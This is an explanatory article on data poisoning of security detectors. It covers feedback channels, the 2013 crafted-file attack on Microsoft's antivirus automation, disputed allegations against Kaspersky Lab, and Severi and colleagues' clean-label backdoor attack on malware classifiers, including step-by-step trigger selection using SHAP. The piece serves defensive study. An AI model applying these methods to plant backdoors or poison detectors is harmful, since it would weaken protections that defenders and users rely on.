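# Data poisoning of AI systems for threat detection, fraud screening and biometric authentication

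## How security detectors learn from the people they watch

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or alters examples so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. Malware scanners, spam filters, network intrusion detectors, payment-fraud screens and face-recognition locks are unusually exposed to this attack. All are detectors, meaning systems that sort files, messages, traffic, payments or people into acceptable and suspect. Many keep learning after release, and some of the data they learn from comes from the people they are meant to stop.

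Most detectors learn from labelled examples. A label is the verdict that goes with a training example, such as "malicious" or "legitimate". Engineers turn each example into numbers (the size of a file, the words in a message, the hour and amount of a payment), and a training algorithm searches for the rule that agrees best with the labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write a common form of this search as

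$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\,\rho(f)$$

Here $x$ is an example, $y$ is its label and $f$ is a candidate rule. The function $\ell$ penalizes wrong answers, $\rho(f)$ measures the rule's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much that complexity counts against it. The sum is the part that matters for poisoning, because every training example adds a term to it that does not depend on who supplied the example.

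Other detectors learn without examples of attacks. An anomaly detector learns from a record of normal behaviour, such as several weeks of traffic on an office network, and raises an alarm when later behaviour differs enough from it. It therefore treats everything that happened during the recording as normal, including anything an intruder did. A face lock similarly stores a template, a numerical record of the owner's face, and compares each new face with it.

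Detectors make two kinds of error, and an attacker may want to cause either. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it passes.

### Concept drift and retraining

Training of this kind usually assumes that the data a detector sees in use will resemble its training data, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. In security, the two diverge over time. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, define concept drift as change over time in the statistical properties of the data, compared with the data used to build the model. Some of this drift is not aimed at the detector. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists bug fixes, new functions and new compiler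 versions among the reasons malware changes, alongside deliberate attempts to avoid detection.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) measured how drift affects malware detection on a public collection of Windows programs. They trained a conventional classifier on files that had appeared by September 2019 and did not retrain it. Within a year its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 (1 is perfect). Monthly retraining reduced the share of malware missed, averaged over the test months, from 6.4 to 4.2 per cent.

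So operators regularly build a new version of the model with data collected since the last one. They can retrain on a fixed schedule or only when a statistical monitor detects drift. Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate, but that retraining only after drift meant training fewer models. They add that the whole process could easily run automatically. Automation saves money, but it could also remove the analyst who might have questioned a strange batch of files.

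Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) argue in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that once a detector is in service, an attacker can affect its training data only if the operator retrains it on data collected during operation. Not retraining the detector prevents this, but its accuracy then declines over time.

Retraining may be partly avoidable. Saul and colleagues built a system that combines a conventional classifier with detection rules written by a language model, and its F1 score stayed at 0.975 over the same year without any retraining. The result deserves some caution because the language model is several years newer than the malware in the test, and its training data may have included information about that malware.

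### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, divides attacks by the stage at which they occur. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker disguises an input so that the model misjudges it, but does not change the model itself. Spammers do this when they misspell words that filters look for. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli) describes how spammers began to put their text inside images in 2005, then covered the images with random noise once filter-makers had learned to read them.

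Data poisoning happens during training and changes the sum in the formula, which in turn changes $f^*$. Evasion leaves $f^*$ fixed and changes the $x$ that someone feeds to it.

A targeted attack makes the detector misjudge particular inputs while it works normally on the rest. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that only counts words. A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless-looking messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The words are the same, so a filter that has learned to accept the decoy will tend to accept the advertisement too. This works only if the filter retrains on the decoys before the campaign starts, and it works less well for words the filter already strongly associates with spam, such as "Viagra". A targeted attack can also aim to cause a false positive, such as getting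 a competitor's message blocked.

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to cause so many errors that the detector becomes useless or harmful. For example, a spammer fills obvious spam with ordinary business words. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, so the next version of the filter associates the ordinary words with spam and starts to block normal mail. Vassilev and colleagues note that these attacks usually show up in routine performance figures, but they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

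A backdoor is a learned association between a trigger chosen by the attacker and a wrong decision. For example, an office door camera with a backdoor might recognise staff reliably but admit anyone who wears one particular pair of sunglasses. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment that used sunglasses and earrings as such triggers. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later present it at the door.

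Attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls. In the crudest kind, the attacker changes labels, so that known malware enters the training set as "legitimate". In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels, so the examples must do damage even when somebody else labels them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but consider the scenario more realistic.

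### The feedback channels

Which of these attacks are possible depends on the feedback channel, meaning any route by which new examples or labels reach the next version of a detector.

| Channel | Where the label comes from | What the attacker controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples that anyone can submit | Antivirus signatures or analysts | The example |
| User reports | The user who presses the button | The label; both, if the attacker also sent the message |
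| Other vendors' verdicts | Another firm's detector | The example, and the label only by fooling that firm |
| Behaviour kept as "normal" | The absence of an alarm | The example, and in effect the label |
| Delayed outcomes such as chargebacks | A later dispute, or the absence of one | The example, and sometimes the label |
| Template updates | The lock's own decision to accept a face | The example, and in effect the label once the lock accepts it |
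| Bought or downloaded data and models | The supplier | Both, if the attacker is the supplier or can tamper with its product |

The standard example of a clean-label attack uses submitted samples. Anyone can upload a file to a threat-intelligence platform, a shared service that collects and scans suspicious files, and security firms draw training data from these platforms. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) base their experiments on this arrangement. They assume that the defender labels every file correctly but receives too many to inspect them closely enough to notice subtle changes. A 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus automation also involved submitted files.

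With user reports, the situation is nearly reversed. An attacker who opens a few hundred mailboxes can press "not spam" in all of them, and if the attacker also wrote the messages, they control both the message and its label in each training example.

Network monitors, fraud screens and self-updating face locks often learn from examples that nobody has confirmed are harmless. Traffic counts as normal because no alarm sounded. A payment counts as legitimate because no chargeback (the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it) followed. A face enters the template because the lock accepted it. An attacker who stays just inside the current limits therefore gets the desired label by default. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same weakness in detectors for industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its sensor readings shift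 over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, and the retrained detector may then miss the real attack.

Bought or downloaded data and models give an attacker the most control, because a supplier can tamper with examples, labels or the trained model. This route also takes the most effort, because the attacker has to become a supplier, break into one, or plant material in a public dataset that others will download. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that an attacker with limited money could plant material in a public dataset.

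### What draws attackers to poisoning

In many uses of machine learning, an attacker who wants to poison a model must first find a way into its training data, but spammers and malware authors already produce some of the data that security detectors learn from. Saul and colleagues cite earlier work which found that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The developers do this to evade detection, but their drafts also enter the pools from which defenders collect examples.

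Because harmful examples are rare, each one carries more weight in training. Suppose a company trains its fraud screen on 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,100 are fraudulent, and 100 of the frauds are labelled "legitimate". The mislabelled payments are 9.1 per cent of the frauds but only 0.01 per cent of all the data, which a routine quality check could easily miss. A poison share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplied, therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured against all the data or only part of it, such as the frauds.

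The screen won't necessarily miss 9.1 per cent of fraud, because the damage depends on which payments are mislabelled. Engineers can rebalance lopsided data by copying the rare examples many times, as Yang and colleagues did with malware. If the 100 mislabelled payments look like the other 1,000 frauds, copies of those 1,000 outweigh the wrong labels and the damage is probably small. If all 100 belong to a single scheme, and hardly any payment from that scheme is labelled correctly, engineers have almost nothing to copy and the screen learns to treat the scheme's payments as legitimate.

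Testing may not reveal the problem, because the test data can contain the same wrong labels. If a screen catches 900 of the 1,000 correctly labelled frauds and none of the 100 mislabelled ones, it will appear to catch 90 per cent of frauds but will actually catch 900 of 1,100, or about 82 per cent.

Good labels are also slow and expensive to get. A cardholder may dispute a payment only after the model has been retrained with it as a legitimate example. Malware analysts can check only a fraction of the files they receive. In one setting studied by Yang and colleagues, the defender inspects 500 of about 6,200 files. Firms make up part of the shortfall by using each other's verdicts, so one firm's mistake can become another's training label. Agreement between several vendors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since they may all have copied the same error.

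Finally, a successful poisoning has a lasting effect. Disguising a malicious file gets one file past the detector, and the defender can block that disguise after finding it, but a poisoned model keeps making the same error until somebody retrains it on clean data. Routine retraining may not fix the error, because some operators mix old examples with new ones to keep the model from forgetting older threats, and the old examples may include the poison.

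### Why evasion is often the better bargain

However, evasion often takes less effort than poisoning and works immediately. Yang and colleagues allow a fairly direct comparison, because they used the same file modification both to disguise malware and as a backdoor trigger. With a moderate limit on how far the attacker could alter a file, the disguise alone got 97.6 per cent of malicious Windows programs past the classifier. Inserting 1,000 poisoned files into the training set raised that to 99.9 per cent. To gain those 2.3 percentage points, the attacker had to get the files into the training set (a little under 3 per cent of it, if the set previously held equal numbers of malicious and harmless files) and wait for the retraining. The experiment also favoured the poisoner, since every file added at retraining came from the attacker.

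Poisoning raises the attacker's success rate by more when the attacker can change less. Under a tighter limit, the rate for Windows programs was 77.7 per cent with evasion alone and 85.5 per cent with poisoning. For a collection of Android apps, with at most 50 features open to change and 4,000 poisoned files, the rates were 72.1 and about 88 per cent. These figures are for the classifier alone. When it was paired with one design of drift monitor, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success.

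In practice, attackers seem to use simpler methods than these. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial samples, in which the attackers had mostly used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Vassilev and colleagues also consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process, though they list a few documented cases.

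However easy evasion is, it changes only how a detector classifies the attacker's own inputs. An attacker who wants a rival's mail blocked or a harmless program quarantined on other people's machines generally has to change the detector itself, and for an outsider the obvious way to do that is through the feedback channels.

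## The 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus automation

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began reporting three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson portal service and a utility called File Scout. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, put the number of affected customers in the hundreds of thousands. Microsoft corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours. Its engineers traced the cause to hundreds of specially made files that somebody had fed into the company's automated systems the day before.

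Hong Jia and Dennis Batchelder of Microsoft, where Batchelder directed antimalware research, presented the case at the Virus Bulletin conference in Berlin that October. Their abstract and slides are the main evidence for it. They are a company's account of its own failure, and many of the slides have only a few words per point. But the slides identify several of the files by their hashes (digital fingerprints), so other antivirus firms could look up the same files, and at least three later described similar attacks on their own products.

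### From a submitted file to a signature

A signature is a stored pattern that an antivirus program looks for in files. It can be a checksum that identifies one particular file, or a stretch of code that many variants of a malicious program share. Microsoft had automated most of the work of producing signatures because new malware arrived in large volumes and each piece was in use only briefly. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe the process roughly as follows:

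1. Files arrive from customers and from other security companies, along with telemetry, the reports that installed copies of the antivirus program send back.
2. Software examines each file's contents, runs the file, compares it with patterns written by analysts and checks the verdicts of other vendors' scanners.
3. A classification system combines these results with the file's reputation. It then assigns a verdict and, for malware, a family name.
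4. A signature generator picks the pattern that fits the file best and sends it towards release.
5. Telemetry from customers' machines shows whether the new signature is flagging harmless files.

To prevent false positives, Microsoft tested signatures before release, kept large lists of known clean files and monitored new signatures once they were in use. Batchelder and Jia do not explain why these checks missed the three programs. One likely reason is that the programs were not on the clean lists. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian antivirus firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had false positives because nobody can gather all the clean files in the world.

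### The crafted files

Between 6 March and 12 April, Microsoft received about 300 files that Batchelder and Jia call "crafted clean files". Somebody had taken ordinary programs and inserted fragments of antivirus signatures, some of them Microsoft's own, into the part of each file that normally holds icons and text. The sender used the Tor network to stay anonymous and submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products and passes them on to the products' makers. Microsoft had never seen any of these files in ordinary circulation.

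Microsoft's automation misclassified the crafted files as disguised malware. Nearly everything in each file was the original program's code, so the signature generator selected a pattern from that clean code. It also used what Microsoft called a "proactive" signature, presumably one meant to catch variants as well as the sample itself. The signature therefore matched the untouched program on customers' computers. A partner company also had a false positive after copying a signature.

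The accounts of the files differ slightly. According to Jia and Batchelder's abstract, hundreds arrived the day before the false detections, while the slides spread about 300 over five weeks, so most probably came at the start. Batchelder later told Reuters that somebody had put bad code into a legitimate file, but the slides show fragments of signatures. If the files contained only signature fragments, they were harmless and Microsoft's verdict on them was false. If the inserted code could do harm, the verdict was right and the only error was that the signature was too broad.

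A different kind of file began to arrive on 29 April, and Microsoft had counted about 2,000 of them by October. These were junk files, assembled from signature fragments and filler, and apparently meant to exploit a weak checksum. Some of Microsoft's automatic signatures identified a file by its CRC, a short checksum designed to catch accidental copying errors. It is fairly easy to make two different files share a CRC, so a signature for a junk file could also match a legitimate program. Batchelder and Jia show one junk file that had the same CRC as a known Trojan and another that had the same CRC as VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing Game Boy games. They report that this "almost" caused a false positive.

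Microsoft assumed that the sender was using the clean files to look for weaknesses in the automation and the junk files to look for weaknesses in the signatures. Batchelder and Jia also sketched a scenario, labelled "future", in which an attacker alters real malware so that its signature also matches a chosen victim's clean program. On their reading, the false detections of 7 March may have been a by-product of somebody's test, and the sender may not have been interested in printers.

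### Why the automation accepted the files

The attack relied mainly on the signature fragments. When another vendor's scanner found a piece of its own signature in a crafted file, it flagged the file. Microsoft gave weight to the verdicts of vendors it trusted, and the sender seems to have chosen fragments that would trigger those vendors' scanners. This let the sender get files labeled malicious without being able to label them directly.

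Many vendors then shared the files with each other and wrote signatures for them. Each new detection made the files look more dangerous and more important. Batchelder and Jia call this "artificial escalation".

A hypothetical example shows why agreement between vendors was poor evidence. Suppose a company automatically blocks any file that three trusted vendors flag, and each vendor wrongly flags 1 per cent of unusual but harmless files. If the vendors decide independently, all three will wrongly flag about one such file in a million, but if two of them copy the third, that rises to about one in a hundred. An attacker can make the error certain by choosing a harmless file that the third vendor is sure to flag.

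The files also reached AV-Test, a German laboratory that compares antivirus products, and two ended up in its August 2013 test set. Andreas Marx of AV-Test explained that vendors give samples to aggregators, which share them with testers and other vendors, and that testers check what they can but ultimately trust the vendors. Two files would hardly change a product's score, but a product that correctly ignored them would count as having missed them. This gives vendors a reason to add useless detections, which add further support to the false verdict.

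### Microsoft's searches and repairs

Microsoft also checked whether anyone had already used its products in an attack. Its engineers searched the previous three months for false positives that might have been tests of the signature weakness. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

Microsoft also worried that fake customers could change a file's reputation by sending false telemetry. It checked the computers that reported through Tor, about one in 100,000. These seemed to be four times as infected as normal machines but sent junk telemetry at only a tenth of the usual rate, and Microsoft found no sign of poisoning. The search was narrow, because a sender who used Tor for the files could have sent false telemetry through an ordinary connection. Still, there is no evidence that anybody poisoned the telemetry, though Batchelder and Jia mention "suspect telemetry" at the start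 of their slides.

They list these repairs:

| Weakness | Change |
| --- | --- |
| The generator took signatures from the clean parts of crafted files | Detect crafted clean files automatically, and give them only static signatures |
| Static signatures relied on a CRC | Require a matching SHA-1 hash |
| Telemetry might be false | Monitor it for anomalies |
| Copied verdicts and re-sharing made files look important | Stop giving files "credit" for detections, ask companies that share samples to attest where they came from, warn other vendors and set up a joint working group |

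The change to SHA-1 is the most clear-cut of these. Because SHA-1 is a cryptographic hash, making a new file that matches the SHA-1 hash of somebody else's program is vastly harder than matching its CRC. A static signature that requires a SHA-1 match affects almost no other files, so a wrong verdict does little damage. However, it won't catch variants, which is presumably why Microsoft limited this rule to crafted files. The rule therefore helps only if the software can identify crafted files. Asking for a sample's origin has a similar limit, since a vendor that received a file through two intermediaries may not know where it came from.

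Batchelder and Jia give no measurements of how well the repairs worked. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, former chief technology officer of the antivirus company AVG, described about four waves of doctored samples a year over four years, the last of them in early 2013. He said the waves stopped after AVG installed special filters and improved its detection engine. The filters may have been the reason, or the sender may have lost interest.

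### Earlier experiments with harmless files

Antivirus companies had known for years that false verdicts could spread. *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on Kaspersky Lab's research site Securelist, describes an experiment in which a German computer magazine made a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. The results were public by October 2009.

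Kaspersky then repeated the experiment for a press tour in Moscow in January 2010. Its staff made 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, all ten falsely labelled files had detections from up to 14 other companies.

Later accounts mix up these two experiments. Reuters reported that Kaspersky had made ten files, while KrebsOnSecurity reported that the German magazine had made them. Kaspersky's 2010 post, the source closest to the events, explains the confusion. The magazine made one file, and Kaspersky made 20 and mislabelled ten of them. Kaspersky Lab (2015) also gave the number of Kaspersky's files as 20.

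Saying that 14 companies copied Kaspersky overstates the result. ESET, a rival antivirus company, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had called them all "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Some products may also have flagged the files on their own, through heuristics (general rules about what malware tends to look like). Kaspersky's post gives no results for the ten files the company left unlabelled, which could have shown how often this happened. Kaspersky accepted that aggressive heuristics probably explained some detections, and added that its own products had at times flagged files because other scanners did.

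After the experiment, at least two products flagged a trivial "hello world" program that somebody had built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET asked whether some vendor's software had learned from the false detections to treat anything built that way as suspicious. That would be more worrying than copying, because ten wrong labels would have affected programs that nobody had labelled, but ESET offered no proof that it had happened.

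Sharov said that Dr.Web ran a similar test more than three years before his 2015 interview. Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were harmless. The laboratory reported that seven products flagged them, and a week later about half of all the products did. Dr.Web never flagged the files itself, so the false verdicts started elsewhere, probably with heuristics that reacted to the modification. Sharov concluded that many products follow the leaders. The increase over the week fits his conclusion, but he was speaking from memory and the interview includes no data.

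Comparative tests gave companies a reason to copy. Kaspersky argued that testers who scanned hundreds of thousands of files could not check them all, so they relied partly on what other scanners reported. A product that failed to flag a harmless file that others had flagged would then look worse than its competitors. ESET agreed that some testers did this but thought Kaspersky was wrong to expect a new style of test to solve the problem, because the industry needed to validate its samples. Kaspersky's Magnus Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley later stated jointly, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false positives spread from vendor to vendor and biased tests.

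Copying also has a reasonable defence. In a comment on the KrebsOnSecurity article, a reader, Kurt Wismer, argued that companies which share their findings are dividing up the labour, and that rechecking every verdict would waste the benefit. ESET put the flow at tens of thousands of samples a day in 2010, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry* reported about 1.2 million files a day at VirusTotal alone in 2016. No company's analysts could examine them all. But borrowing a verdict saves work only if somebody examined the file, and a company that sees 14 detections can't easily tell whether anyone did.

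Some antivirus companies kept copying others' verdicts after the 2013 attack. In *Darwinism in IT security, pt. 3* (2016), Eugene Kaspersky complained that some companies copied verdicts from VirusTotal wholesale, including the names that other firms had invented for malware. A Trend Micro executive made a similar claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, saying that some smaller firms used VirusTotal's data instead of their own signatures. Both were commenting after VirusTotal announced, in its blog post *Maintaining a healthy community* (4 May 2016), that companies must contribute their own scanners to the public service to receive other companies' verdicts. Under this rule, a company that contributes a scanner can still copy verdicts without checking them.

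### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees accused the company of sabotaging its rivals for more than ten years, most intensively from 2009 to 2013. They said company researchers spent weeks or months figuring out how competitors' detectors worked, inserted bad code into common programs and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his company's work.

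Both sources were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Microsoft, AVG and Avast would not comment on the allegation. Batchelder had told his staff not to try to identify the sender, because he thought it was more important to fix a system that relied on trust.

Kaspersky Lab denied the allegations, calling such conduct unethical, dishonest and illegal, and said it had been a victim itself. Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that for several months in 2012 his company received modified copies of the Steam games client, the Chinese messaging program QQ and a games program from the Russian company Mail.ru. Somebody had added malicious code to them, apparently in the places where automated systems would look for it. Kaspersky's systems added several dozen of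 these files to their malware database. In November, the real owners released new versions of their programs, and Kaspersky's products blocked them because they closely resembled files in the database.

In this account, the stored verdicts may all have been correct, since the modified files did contain malicious code. The error was applying those verdicts to clean programs that looked similar. An attack like this could work even if an analyst had checked every submitted file.

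Two weeks after its first report, Reuters published a second, based on 2009 emails that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In one he wrote of wanting to hit AVG with "their falses", which former employees took to mean false positives. In another he said that the company had used the method against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003. A Chinese expert who had worked with both Kaspersky Lab and Jiangmin, a local company, told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had published fake detections so that Jiangmin would copy them and cause problems on its own customers' machines. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from sources with a hidden agenda.

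If the emails are genuine, they are fairly strong evidence that Kaspersky considered such attacks. But they were written more than three years before the Microsoft incident, and Reuters noted that they do not confirm an attack on AVG. The dates of AVG's waves of samples fit the former employees' story, but the sources don't connect the samples to anyone in particular. The 2010 experiment adds little because it shows only that Kaspersky understood the weakness, as did anyone else who had read about it by then.

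Kaspersky Lab's defence also has gaps. The company could have attacked others even though it was attacked itself in 2012, and it declined to give Reuters copies of the doctored samples it had received. Sharov, who ran Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, doubted the allegation and questioned its timing, since relations between Russia and the United States were worsening.

Vendors exchanged information at a private meeting during the October 2013 conference but didn't find the culprit. According to Kaspersky, they considered that the sender might be another antivirus company, or a powerful attacker adjusting its malware to avoid detection. Avast employees had found doctored network drivers in many language versions, and Ondrej Vlcek of Avast suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun. Nobody has publicly identified who sent the files to Microsoft.

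### Signatures and learned models

Much of the automation that failed in 2013 wrote signatures. It was not machine learning in the modern sense, because it did not search for a rule that best fitted a large set of labelled examples. Microsoft's classification system combined several kinds of evidence, but Batchelder and Jia do not say whether any part of it was a trained model.

The numbers from this case are a poor guide to attacks on trained models. A single crafted file could produce a bad signature, but in a model's training data it would be one example among perhaps millions, so an attacker would usually need more of them. Recovery was also easier, because withdrawing three signatures takes less work than retraining a model on clean data.

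However, the attack depended on outsiders being able to submit files, on labels from other companies' scanners, and on software that extended each label to similar files, not on how Microsoft turned labels into detections. The same three conditions often hold for trained malware classifiers. Kaspersky's comparison of new programs with its malware database is already close to nearest-neighbour classification, a simple form of machine learning that gives a new item the label of the stored examples it most resembles. Researchers have since designed backdoor attacks on trained malware classifiers that would enter through the same sharing platforms.

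### The ransomware mutants

In a later incident on VirusTotal, somebody allegedly did poison trained models. The security company McAfee reported the incident, and the American non-profit research organisation MITRE lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Many samples had reached a sharing platform within a short time. They contained equivalent text, shared between 74 and 98 per cent of their code and had the same compile time, which suggests that they all came from one original. Somebody had used a public tool called metame, which rewrites a program's code, to turn that original into many mutants. Most of the mutants would not run, but several vendors still began to classify them as the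 ransomware.

McAfee observed that much. MITRE's entry also states that the mutants "poisoned the dataset the ML model(s) use" to identify the family, but this is an inference that the entry does not support. It names no vendor or model, gives no error rates from before and after the upload, and lists no references. The original version, added to an earlier MITRE collection in keithmanville's *added VirusTotal case-study* (2020), credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee but gives no further evidence. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

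The vendors were arguably right to identify the mutants as ransomware, because a broken copy still contains the ransomware's code even though it is harmless to run. But a model trained on hundreds of the mutants might learn to recognise the marks that metame leaves rather than the ransomware itself, and might then flag harmless programs processed with the same tool. A vendor could test this by training one model with the mutants and one without, then comparing their errors on working ransomware and on clean files. MITRE's entry doesn't include such a comparison.

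The uploader's purpose is unknown too. The mutants may have been drafts that a malware developer was testing against public scanners. If so, the uploader was trying to evade detection, and any effect on a model's training data was accidental.

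## Hidden triggers in the training data of malware classifiers

Since 2020, several research groups have planted backdoors in malware classifiers and compared them with clean models. They all used research datasets and models they had trained themselves, so their results show what is possible but not whether anyone has done this to a commercial product.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that later groups compare their work with. The researchers, from Northeastern University and the security company FireEye, presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. Their clean-label attack enters the training data through submitted files.

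### Harmless programs with honest labels

The attack goes through these steps:

1. As the trigger, the attacker chooses a pattern, meaning particular values for a few of the properties that the classifier measures, such as a file's size or the number of its sections.
2. The attacker alters harmless programs so that they carry the pattern and still work.
3. The attacker uploads them to a threat-intelligence platform. The antivirus engines there find nothing wrong and label them harmless, which is correct.
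4. A security company adds the files to its training set. The pattern now appears in many harmless files and in little or no malware, so the training algorithm learns to treat it as a sign of harmlessness.
5. The attacker puts the same pattern into real malware. The classifier gives the file credit for the pattern, and the credit outweighs the evidence against it.

An analyst who rechecked every uploaded program by hand would confirm that it was harmless, so better labelling does nothing to stop the attack.

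Severi and colleagues trace the idea to a 2006 attack on systems that generated signatures for computer worms. Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker could load worms with irrelevant features, wait for the system to rely on those features, and then leave them out of the next worm. The attacker didn't need to control any labels either.

### How importance scores guide the choice of pattern

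The Windows classifiers in the experiment measured 2,351 features of each file, far too many for an attacker to try every combination. Severi and colleagues narrowed the search with SHAP, a method that researchers normally use to explain a model's decisions. SHAP splits the model's score for a file into one contribution per feature:

$$\text{score}(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

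Here $\phi_0$ is a starting value and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$. A positive contribution pushes the file towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". The score is on a logarithmic scale that converts directly into a probability. Suppose a malicious file has a score of +4, or a 98 per cent probability of being malware. If poisoned training has given the pattern a contribution of −6, adding the pattern lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 12 per cent, even though all the incriminating features are still there.

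Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how much the model relies on it and in which direction. Severi and colleagues used these sums in two ways. The first was to pick features the model relies on heavily and give them values for which it has little evidence, so that a modest number of poisoned files can dominate that region of the data. However, after three or four features, the resulting pattern usually matches no genuine program, which makes the poisoned files conspicuous.

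The second way was to build the pattern one feature at a time from values common among harmless programs, at each step considering only programs that had all the values chosen so far. Hundreds or thousands of harmless programs share the finished pattern, so the poisoned files blend in with them.

### Results on Windows, PDF and Android files

Most of the tests used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. Poisoning 1 per cent of this training set takes 6,000 files. The two victim models were a LightGBM model, which combines 100 decision trees, and a neural network. The researchers counted only malware that a clean model recognised, so the detection rate before poisoning was 100 per cent.

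| Victim model | What the attacker could alter | Poison share of the training set | Marked malware still detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM | Any 8 features | 0.25% | 30.9% |
| LightGBM | Any 8 features | 1% | 2.8% |
| Neural network | Any 32 features, blended pattern | 1% | 5.1% |
| LightGBM, known only through queries | 17 features that a tool can change in real files | 1% | 44.6% |
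| PDF classifier | 30 features | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Android classifier | 30 features | 2% | 42.9% |

On ordinary files, the accuracy of the poisoned LightGBM models was on average within 0.1 percentage points of the clean model's, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

The first three rows describe changes to lists of numbers, but an attacker has to change actual programs. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which scrambles the data and makes it very hard to edit a file to give a feature a chosen value. Only 35 features could be edited directly, and the researchers were left with 17 after removing those that depended on one another. The tool they built to set these 17 in working programs failed on about a quarter of the harmless programs they tried, mostly because the files were already too large for the chosen pattern. Of the malware it successfully modified,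 only 61 to 66 per cent still behaved maliciously in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files.

More poison did not always help the attacker. With a conspicuous 16-feature pattern, the neural network's detection rate for malware carrying the pattern rose from 21.0 to 53.8 per cent when the poison share increased from 0.5 to 2 per cent. The researchers say only that the size of the pattern mattered more for this model than the amount of poison.

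The pattern might also disguise malware without any poisoning, as it largely did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Severi and colleagues leave it unclear whether the clean model recognised the malware before or after they added the pattern. Disguise is an unlikely explanation for the neural network's results with conspicuous patterns, because before poisoning the network often mistook harmless programs with these patterns for malware. It could still explain the results with blended patterns, since a combination that is common in harmless software may well make malware look harmless to a clean model too.

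### Filters that failed and one that helped

Severi and colleagues tested three ways of removing poisoned files before training. They gave the defender help, including a small set of trusted files and the knowledge that the attacker would target the most important features. All three filters therefore used only the 32 most important features. The table gives the results for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 realistic features.

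| Filter | Conspicuous pattern: poison removed | Harmless files lost | Blended pattern: poison removed | Harmless files lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering, which looks for unusually tight groups | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures, which look for an unusual direction in the data | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest, which looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

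The isolation forest removed all the conspicuous poisoned files, along with about 4 per cent of the harmless ones, and restored detection of marked malware from 55.8 to 99.2 per cent. This result depended on using the reduced list of features. When run on all 2,351 features, the same algorithm found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files. Clustering removed roughly a third of the harmless training data and still missed almost half of the poisoned files.

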